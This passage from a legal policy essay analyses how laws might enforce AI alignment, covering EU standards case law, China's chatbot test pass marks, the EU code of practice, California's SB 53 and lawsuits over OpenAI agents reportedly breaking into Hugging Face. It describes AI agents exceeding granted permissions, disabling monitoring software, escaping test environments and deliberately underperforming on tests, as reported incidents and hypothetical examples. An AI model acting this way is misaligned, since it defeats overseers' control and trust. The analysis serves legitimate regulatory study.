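The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked. The builder blamed the crushed stone under the floors, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. It sued the supplier, Irish Asphalt, and the dispute partly concerned a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the European court could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

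In James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt, a dispute over stone sold for building work, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because a standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It reasoned that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that the essential requirements in the legislation strictly govern what the standard may contain. EU product law presumed that products meeting the standard were fit for use, but the Court held that this presumption did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. If the law presumed that AI systems meeting a technical standard satisfied an alignment duty, that presumption would likewise not necessarily protect a provider from a customer's claim for breach of contract.

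The second case concerned free access to European standards, which people normally have to buy. The standards bodies depend on the income. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the nickel that jewellery and similar objects release onto the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal.

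In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that there is an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright protects the standards. The Commission's proposed reforms would provide free access through dedicated online collections.

Both rulings would make an alignment standard more suitable as a basis for fines. Courts could settle disputes about its meaning, and a company or a member of the public could read it without paying. But the reasoning in *James Elliott* shows why Clause A is a poor basis for a standard. The Court accepted private drafting because the legislature had already set the essential requirements. If the legislature's only requirement were alignment with human values, the committee could put almost anything in the standard,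 and the Commission would have nothing definite to check the draft against.

### Who would choose the values?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work of the committee drafting the AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. The group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations, and officials replied that they held no documents listing them.

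The European Commission answered that it supervises the process closely. Seven of its officials attend the committee as non-voting observers, and five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts but do not draft the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, but it said it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements.

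The European Ombudsman was not fully satisfied and asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more transparency in the development of the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Publishing the experts' names would help people see who has influence, but engineers from universities and charities would have no better mandate to choose society's values than engineers from Google. Defenders of the European method reply that the experts do not choose values, because the legislature decides what to protect and a standard only describes procedures for protecting it.

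This reply is convincing for EN 18286. Whether a company should keep records of its design decisions for five years or ten is not a major moral question. The reply is less convincing where a standard has to specify how much is enough, or how to measure something contested.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have the required qualification. A perfectly accurate CV-sorting system would select 40% of the men and 20% of the women. A standard that required equal selection rates would force the system to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. A standard that required only accuracy would allow the unequal result. Either requirement is easy to write as a formula, but the committee drafting the standard cannot choose between them on engineering grounds.

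The committee could avoid choosing a measure of fairness by requiring each company to select one and record its reasons. The standard would then be about procedure, but each company would still have to make the value judgment. In a democracy, there is a strong case that the legislature should make it.

The division of labour between the legislature and the standards committee would depend on what the law meant by "aligned". If the law required a model to act as its provider intends, a standard could be almost entirely procedural. It might require the provider to write down the intended behaviour before release, test the model against that document, investigate departures from it and keep the results. This is close to verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Standards bodies have long written such procedures for other products. If the law required alignment with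 human values, the committee would first have to decide what to put in the specification. It could do this legitimately only if the legislature had already decided most of it, for instance by listing the offences that a model must not commit.

### American limits on private lawmaking

American courts also limit legislatures' power to let private bodies make law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The justices objected strongly to giving companies power over their competitors. An alignment standard written mostly by the largest AI developers and binding on smaller ones would invite the same objection.

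But private bodies may help if a public authority keeps control. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a later coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a similar challenge to a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private company calculates the fund's figures, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

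How much control the authority needs is less certain. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a law that let a private organisation write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could check whether the rules were consistent with the law but could not change them on policy grounds. Congress amended the law within weeks to give the agency that power.

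Some American courts might therefore object to a direct copy of the European method, because the European Commission also cannot rewrite a standard's technical content. Harmonised standards are voluntary, however, and an American company that could comply with an alignment duty in some other way would have less reason to complain that a private body was governing it. The duty would be harder to defend if following the private standard were compulsory.

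Clause C, which requires a model to pass the tests in an Annex before release, raises this problem if the Annex refers to a private body's tests. A reference to a particular version, such as the one published on 1 March 2027, is fairly safe because the legislature has adopted a known text. A reference to "the latest version" would keep the tests up to date but let the private body change the law without anyone's approval. As a sensible compromise, a public agency could review each new version, and could change it before formally adopting it.

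### China's pass marks

China has gone furthest in turning a legal duty about values into numbers. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The official list has twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

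TC260-003, a technical document issued in February 2024 by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, lists 31 risks. Eight of them concern content that violates core socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism or terrorism, stirring up ethnic hatred, and spreading pornography or false information. Most of the twelve core socialist values do not themselves appear in the list. The committee replaced them with descriptions of prohibited content, which an examiner can look for in a chatbot's answers. It is hard to see how anyone could test a chatbot directly for values such as friendship or harmony.

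Providers have to build three banks of questions and test their models on random samples from each. TC260-003 sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Question bank | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
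| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question would pass the first two tests because it would never produce prohibited content, but it would be useless. Providers must therefore use the third bank to show that the model will answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that succeeded this document, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the question banks and pass rates. The "T" means the standard is formally only a recommendation, but providers need a security assessment before they can offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, and the standard sets out what to assess.

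This approach has legal advantages, because a provider knows what score it needs and an official who wants to reject a model has to identify the test it failed. Some discretion remains, since a person or program still has to decide whether each answer is acceptable, but much less than under a bare duty to uphold core socialist values.

The pass marks are based on how often a model gives acceptable answers across a whole sample of questions, which can hide a serious weakness on one subject. The general bank needs only 50 questions on each of the eight political and social risks, so a sample of half the bank would contain about 25 on ethnic hatred. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably but made no other mistakes would score 97.5% and pass. The bank of questions a model should refuse needs only 20 on ethnic hatred, of which about 12 would be in the sample. A model that answered all 12 but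 refused everything else would have refused 96% and would pass that test too. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

Other limits are harder to remove. Providers can write the questions and run the assessment themselves, which makes the test even easier to game. A high score also doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way in a long conversation, and there are statistical limits to what any sample can prove.

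China could define its values this way because one government decides what counts as a violation, and its courts would not strike down the tests as restrictions on political speech. American courts almost certainly would, because a test for subversive opinions regulates speech by its viewpoint. A democratic legislature could still use the technique for conduct that is already illegal, by setting a separate minimum refusal rate for each offense, such as fraud or computer hacking.

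Even a good test of that kind would examine only a model's answers to questions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. To detect such behaviour, an examiner would have to give the model tools and a realistic task and watch what it did.

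## What does the EU code of practice require on misalignment?

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet, and its most detailed text on misalignment is a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must consider misalignment as a possible source of serious risk. But they don't have to show that their models are aligned, and they may release a misaligned model if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

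### Alignment in the AI Act

The code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which refers to alignment in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. This is the intent reading of alignment, and the recital does not specify whose intent counts. Recitals impose no duties of their own, as the unofficial guide *Recitals* explains, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

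The binding duties are in *Article 55*, which applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are roughly the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it with tools and protocols "reflecting the state of the art", which includes trying to make it misbehave;
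- "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources";
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties mentions alignment, but the duty to assess and mitigate risks extends to the sources of those risks, so a provider could hardly claim that misalignment was irrelevant. If a model's tendency to ignore instructions could lead to a disaster, the provider has to deal with that tendency. But a provider can mitigate a risk without eliminating its source, so it might comply by containing a misaligned model instead of correcting it.

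### The Safety and Security chapter

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with misalignment. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause, along with deception, self-replication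 and power-seeking.

Misalignment also appears in a list of "propensities", or tendencies in a model's behaviour, that signatories must treat as potential sources of risk. The list has separate entries for "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values", and gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of the second. Another entry is lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have. This is close to the idea of law-following AI.

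The chapter has a glossary that defines "deception", "near miss" and even "including", but not misalignment, human intent or human values.

Signatories have to produce two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It must contain:

- the criteria by which the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
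- estimates of when its models will pass the highest level they have reached so far;
- the people responsible for managing risk, and the process for updating the framework.

The other document is a model report, which the company must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. It describes how the company intends the model to behave, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead. The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

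### From a test result to a release decision

Suppose a provider is developing an AI agent for office work. In 1,000 test runs, staff tell the agent to write a report using only the files in one folder. In 12 of the runs, it gives itself permission to open other folders, which is a small-scale example of misalignment with human intent.

The provider begins by identifying the risks. It has to consider loss of control whatever its tests show, because that is one of the four specified risks. It also has to write scenarios, for example one in which the agent keeps extending its own access until staff can no longer switch it off.

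The provider then analyses each risk. Its evaluations must be at least state of the art, and must cover the model's propensities as well as its capabilities where these are relevant to the risk. Testers must give the agent the kind of tools it will have in use, look for behaviour they did not expect, and minimise the chance that the agent deceives them. Outside evaluators must normally test the agent too. The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though it may express the result as loosely as "moderate".

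Next, the provider compares the risk with criteria that it wrote itself. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable "tiers", including at least one that the model has not reached. The code requires providers to define these tiers by what a model can do, and adding what it tends to do is optional. The provider might therefore set one tier at "can complete a day's office work unsupervised" and a higher one at "can copy itself to another company's server and keep running". The 12 bad runs would not affect which tier the agent was in. A stricter provider might add that the agent must not exceed its permissions in more than one run in 1,000, and the same agent would then fail.

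Under the looser criteria, the provider would still have to take its test results into account, including the 12 runs, add a safety margin, and justify its claim that the criteria keep the risk acceptable. It might argue that an agent this weak could not do much damage with a few extra files.

Finally, the provider decides whether to proceed. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. Software that blocks access to the other folders might be enough, because the safeguards do not have to change which files the agent tries to open. The provider must explain its decision in the model report and give the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. However, the chapter doesn't require the AI Office to approve the release.

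The same decision applies to developing and using a model, not just to releasing it. Clause C, by contrast, might not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that experts saw the break-in as an example of both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. Under the chapter, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must later analyse the root cause. A provider might still dispute whether the Act covers an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market.

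### What signing the code does

The second paragraph of *Article 55* allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The same paragraph grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a harmonised standard, so following a code does not confer it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that the July 2026 amendments to the Act kept this distinction in the parallel provision for all general-purpose models.

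Suppose the AI Office suspects that a provider tested its model badly. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Office would have to presume that it complied. A provider that had followed the code could offer this as evidence of compliance, but the Act does not require the Office to presume compliance. Samwald and colleagues also state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That alone does not distinguish the code from a harmonised standard, since a presumption of conformity is not conclusive either.

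Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission may also approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure that gives it "general validity" within the EU. Article 55 refers to an "approved" code, so one could argue that a finding of adequacy is not enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats it as enough, and both the Commission and the Board have found the code adequate.

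In practice, signatories may be almost as safe as if they had the presumption. The Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow the code. A company that followed the code faithfully could also argue strongly against a fine on grounds of legal certainty, because the regulator had told it the code was adequate. But the code creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, and signatories can withdraw at any time. To penalise a signatory for poor testing, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not just of the code.

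A provider that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission expects the provider to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures and explaining the gaps, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. The code therefore also affects companies that reject it, and one that had never tested its model for misalignment would probably have to explain why, even though the word "misalignment" does not appear in the article it has to comply with.

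### Who signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so we can infer little about misalignment from the number of signatories.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in other ways. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) noted that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty the code offers. This loss worried critics of the code less than its content did in at least one case, because Meta refused to sign any of it. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported that Meta considered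 the code an obstacle to innovation and thought Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

### Disputes over the drafts

Companies had long complained that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final code is less prescriptive than some of its drafts in at least one respect. The second draft, from December 2024, attached performance indicators to the companies' commitments, and the final version has none. It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed to this change, because the experts who led the drafting had to promise not to disclose details of the process for five years.

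Legislators had the opposite complaint. The third draft, published in March 2025, required providers to assess some risks but let them choose whether to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act told the Commission that this rewrote the law they had agreed. In their view, the Act obliges providers to assess these risks, and only the legislature could change something so essential. They also accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models the law covers, which depends partly on capabilities, with which risks providers must assess.

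The final text partly satisfied them. Signatories must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones. But they have to treat such a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, among other conditions. If a new chatbot gave worse career advice to women, for example, its provider might argue that this risk is not systemic because much older models did the same.

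This dispute affects the values reading of alignment more than the intent reading. Disregard for fundamental rights is the chapter's only example of misalignment with human values, yet a provider could find that its model had this tendency and conclude that it created no systemic risk. That conclusion would not bind a court. If judges agreed with the eight politicians about what the Act requires, a company could follow the code carefully and still breach the Act.

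### How much the code adds to "misalignment"

The code does very little to define misalignment. It distinguishes intent from values, gives one example of bad values, and links misalignment to loss of control. It doesn't set a threshold for how much misbehaviour makes a model misaligned, or explain how to choose between conflicting values. If a legislature copied "misalignment with human values" from the code into Clause A, the clause would be about as vague as before.

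The code is more useful for the intent reading, because the model report must include what developers call a model specification. The provider must state the principles it wants the model to follow, how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The provider must also supply the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation begins. In effect, the provider's intentions are the ones that count, and the report provides the record of them that Clause B needs, made at about the time of release.

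However, the provider writes the specification and could keep it vague. It would be hard to show that a model had departed from an instruction to "be helpful and responsible". The chapter by Samwald and colleagues also doesn't require signatories to test a model against everything in its specification. If a chatbot sometimes recommended particular shares when its provider intended it never to, this would matter under the chapter only if it contributed to a systemic risk.

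The glossary would help with Clause B's other open term, "state of the art". It defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". Best practice is defined as what providers accept as working best, so a provider can't defend a weak test for misalignment just by showing that its competitors use the same one. The forefront is hard to identify, though, because the chapter lists types of evaluation but doesn't specify which are good enough for misalignment. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years and can issue guidance in between.

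Some of the narrower terms would be easier to use in a statute. The chapter defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", and includes cases where a model detects a test and deliberately performs badly. Proving deception could still be difficult, but a court would know what the regulator had to prove without first deciding what human values are.

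## Can developers be held to safety rules they write themselves?

Lawmakers can avoid defining alignment by making developers write their own safety rules. This kind of law requires developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, and penalises them for breaking the framework or lying about it. The regulator then compares what a developer did with what it promised. California has had such a law, SB 53, since January 2026.

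Holding a developer to its own safety promises works much better when they are specific than when they are vague. Because the developer chooses the wording, it has a lot of control over how easily anyone can enforce the law against it.

### From reasonable care to published promises

California first considered something closer to Clause B. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. As first written, it would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a powerful model "lacks hazardous capabilities", according to Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). Legislators passed a version that instead required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The attorney general could have sued over a breach of any provision, as Ifrah Law's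 *New Laws for AI Developers* explains.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most advanced models. He objected to the bill's scope, so we can learn little from the veto about whether a duty of reasonable care is too vague.

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for recommendations. They called for "targeted interventions" in a June 2025 report, and Wiener changed his next bill, SB 53, to follow it more closely. Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

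The duty of care remains only in the preamble. Legislators wrote there that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not require such care.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold that defines a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

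The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors and incident response. The topic closest to misalignment is the risk from models the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. The framework therefore does not have to cover a chatbot that cheats one customer.

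Within this scope, the statute mostly specifies which topics a developer's rules must cover and lets the developer decide what the rules say. For example, a developer has to define thresholds but can decide how high they are.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and a large developer's compliance with its framework. The good-faith exception covers these statements but not the duty to comply. A developer that wrongly said in good faith that it had followed its framework could therefore avoid a penalty for the statement but still be liable for not following the framework.

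Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Even for the smallest company subject to this penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The section mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without risking this penalty.

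### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act much closer to SB 53. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

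Illinois's SB 315 has the same maximum penalties as New York's law but adds yearly independent audits starting in 2028. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much they were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer could truthfully report that they were not involved at all.

Audits matter because outsiders can read a company's safety framework but usually cannot see whether the company follows it. An auditor with access to test records could notice that a company had ignored its own threshold, which a prosecutor might otherwise learn only from a whistleblower. However, the auditor checks the company against its own framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass.

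California's SB 813 of September 2026 concerns outside verification of AI models, and AB 1405 of the same month concerns AI auditors. An early draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors. Registration could help to exclude auditors who approve whatever their clients do, but it would not make developers promise more in the safety rules they write.

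### A promise and a test log

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this promise: "We will not release a model that disables its monitoring software in more than 1 in 1,000 of our pre-release test runs." Its engineers run 2,000 tests on a new model, and the model disables the software in 14 of them, seven times the limit. The company releases the model a week later and publishes a report claiming that it followed its framework.

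The attorney general needs the framework, the test log, the release announcement and the report. The first three show that the company did not follow its framework, and the report contains a false statement about compliance. If a court counted these as two violations, the penalty could reach $2 million. The state would not have to prove that the model was misaligned, that it had harmed anyone, or that 1 in 1,000 was a sensible limit.

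The company would also struggle to argue that it lacked fair notice of a rule it wrote itself. Its best defence might be that the person who wrote the report had not seen the log and had good reason to believe the model had passed. This could excuse the false statement, but it would not excuse the release.

Suppose the framework had instead said, "We take attempts to disable monitoring seriously and will consider them, with other relevant information, when deciding whether to release a model." The tests, the log and the release are the same. The company produces minutes of a short meeting where managers discussed the 14 runs and decided to release the model. It has kept its promise, so there is no case unless it lied about the results.

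The attorney general could argue that such a loose framework does not satisfy SB 53. But the statute requires thresholds for capabilities, not for tendencies such as disabling monitoring, so a company could set a precise threshold for hacking skill and stay vague about what its model tends to do.

The company could also weaken its promise just before the release. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the change and a justification, so the weaker promise might not be public at the time of release. The state would probably argue that the published version binds the developer until it publishes another, but the statute does not settle the point.

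OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage of safety research, for models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model in that category, without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). In a penalty case, such ambiguity would probably help the company, even though the company wrote the rule.

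### Promises and the law of deception

A safety promise can have legal force even if no AI law required it. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC has long applied this test to companies that broke their promises about data security. States have similar laws.

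Suppose the developer in the example had no duty to publish a framework but had put its 1-in-1,000 promise on its sales page. A hospital that bought the model because of that promise would have been misled. If the promise had appeared only in a technical appendix, the company could argue that no customer relied on it. A statement such as "safety is at the heart of what we do" would probably be too vague to be legally deceptive.

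On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, partly on this theory. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

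California's case against OpenAI makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, so a breach of SB 53 could be relevant as an unlawful practice. However, the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 itself had been reported by early December 2026.

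SB 53 may be poorly suited to the incident. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the incidents a developer must report, and the damage probably did not come near $1 billion. OpenAI seemed to recognise a gap in August, when it asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models for break-ins of this kind during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

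The older law may also cost OpenAI more. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million. But if a court counted a misleading assurance to 10,000 customers as 10,000 violations, each defendant would owe $25 million. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This would be a reasonable defense under a duty of effort, where a court would ask what a careful developer could have done. It is a weaker defense against a claim of deception, because a company that promises constant oversight and does not provide it has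 misled people even if its competitors do no better. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, accusing them of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, and its ten counts also include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). An assurance that a product is "safe" is much less specific than a promise about monitoring, so the court may have to decide how safe a chatbot ought to be before deciding whether anyone lied.

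Private groups are using the same body of law. In November 2026 four non-profits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), alleges that the companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended, which is misalignment on the intent reading. Much of its evidence is the companies' own warnings about AI. Such warnings help a company deny that it deceived anyone, but they also help claimants argue that it was unfair to carry on despite them.

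### Will developers promise less?

If a company can be penalised only for breaking its promises, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer. The most careful developers would also face the greatest legal risk, because they have promised the most.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document, provides some evidence for this worry. It used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

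The change shows that a developer can withdraw even its best-known safety promise. Fear of penalties may not have been the reason, since Semafor's headline points to competition. Anthropic had also published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so the voluntary policy was not the main source of its duties under that law. But keeping the documents separate can also limit legal risk, because a company can put cautious commitments in the binding document and more ambitious ones elsewhere, where only the law of deception would apply to them.

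Public comparison gives developers some reason not to weaken their promises. Anyone can compare the large developers' frameworks, and a company that deletes a promise has to justify the change in public. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework. But embarrassment deters a company only if its customers, staff or investors care, and it will have little effect if all the developers weaken their promises together.

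A better reply is to require every framework to include certain content. The legislature could list behaviours such as disabling monitoring, deceiving overseers and breaking into other companies' systems. For each one, a developer would have to publish a test, a numerical limit and the action it will take if a model exceeds the limit. The vague framework in the example would then be illegal from the day the company published it.

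The developer would still choose the limit, and could permit its model to disable monitoring in half of all runs. The legislature could prevent that by setting the limit itself, which would turn the duty into something like Clause C, or by requiring the developer's limit to be reasonable, which would bring back the duty of care that California abandoned with SB 1047.

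## Would a duty to do what is reasonably practicable work for alignment?

British employers already have a duty much like Clause B. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and failing to do so is a crime. Clause B takes its central phrase from this Act, so half a century of British cases gives some idea of how courts would apply the clause to an AI developer.

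The duty would probably work well where a developer left out a precaution that specialists already accept. It would work much less well where nobody knows how likely a disaster is or whether any precaution would prevent it, which is the case for much of alignment. Clause B also leaves open whether a developer that has no methods left to try may release its model.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

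Section 2 of the Act protects employees, and Section 3 protects other people the business may affect, such as contractors, passers-by and the residents of a care home. Section 3 is the closer model for an alignment duty, because most of the people a misaligned model could hurt do not work for its developer. Section 3 might already apply to an AI company operating in Britain, but it is limited to risks to health and safety, so it would not cover a model emptying people's bank accounts.

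A prosecutor doesn't have to show exactly what went wrong. In 2003 a dumper truck tipped over on a building site and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, under a load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established the precise cause, according to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still dismissed the employer's appeal in 2008. It held that prosecutors only have to prove that the employer did not achieve the safety the Act describes, and need not identify specific breaches, according to *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008) from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Prosecutors must still give the defendant fair notice of the case against it.

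A company can also be convicted when nobody is injured. In March 2018 Exolum, which runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines, suspected that a repair clamp on one of them was leaking petrol. Its policy for a suspected leak was to lower the pressure and switch to a less volatile fuel, but managers did neither before sending a team to dig up the pipe. The clamp was dripping, but the team was unhurt. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the company, and a jury convicted it.

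In *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024), Exolum argued that the danger had been hypothetical. The Court of Appeal replied that the risk was neither trivial nor fanciful, and that only chance had kept the leak small. It upheld the convictions but cut the fines from £2.3 million to £1.5 million.

These decisions would help a regulator a great deal, because nobody can yet fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and the British approach would not require anyone to. If a developer suspected that its agents had found a way out of a test environment but let them keep running while it investigated, it would be in much the same position as Exolum, even if the agents had done no damage.

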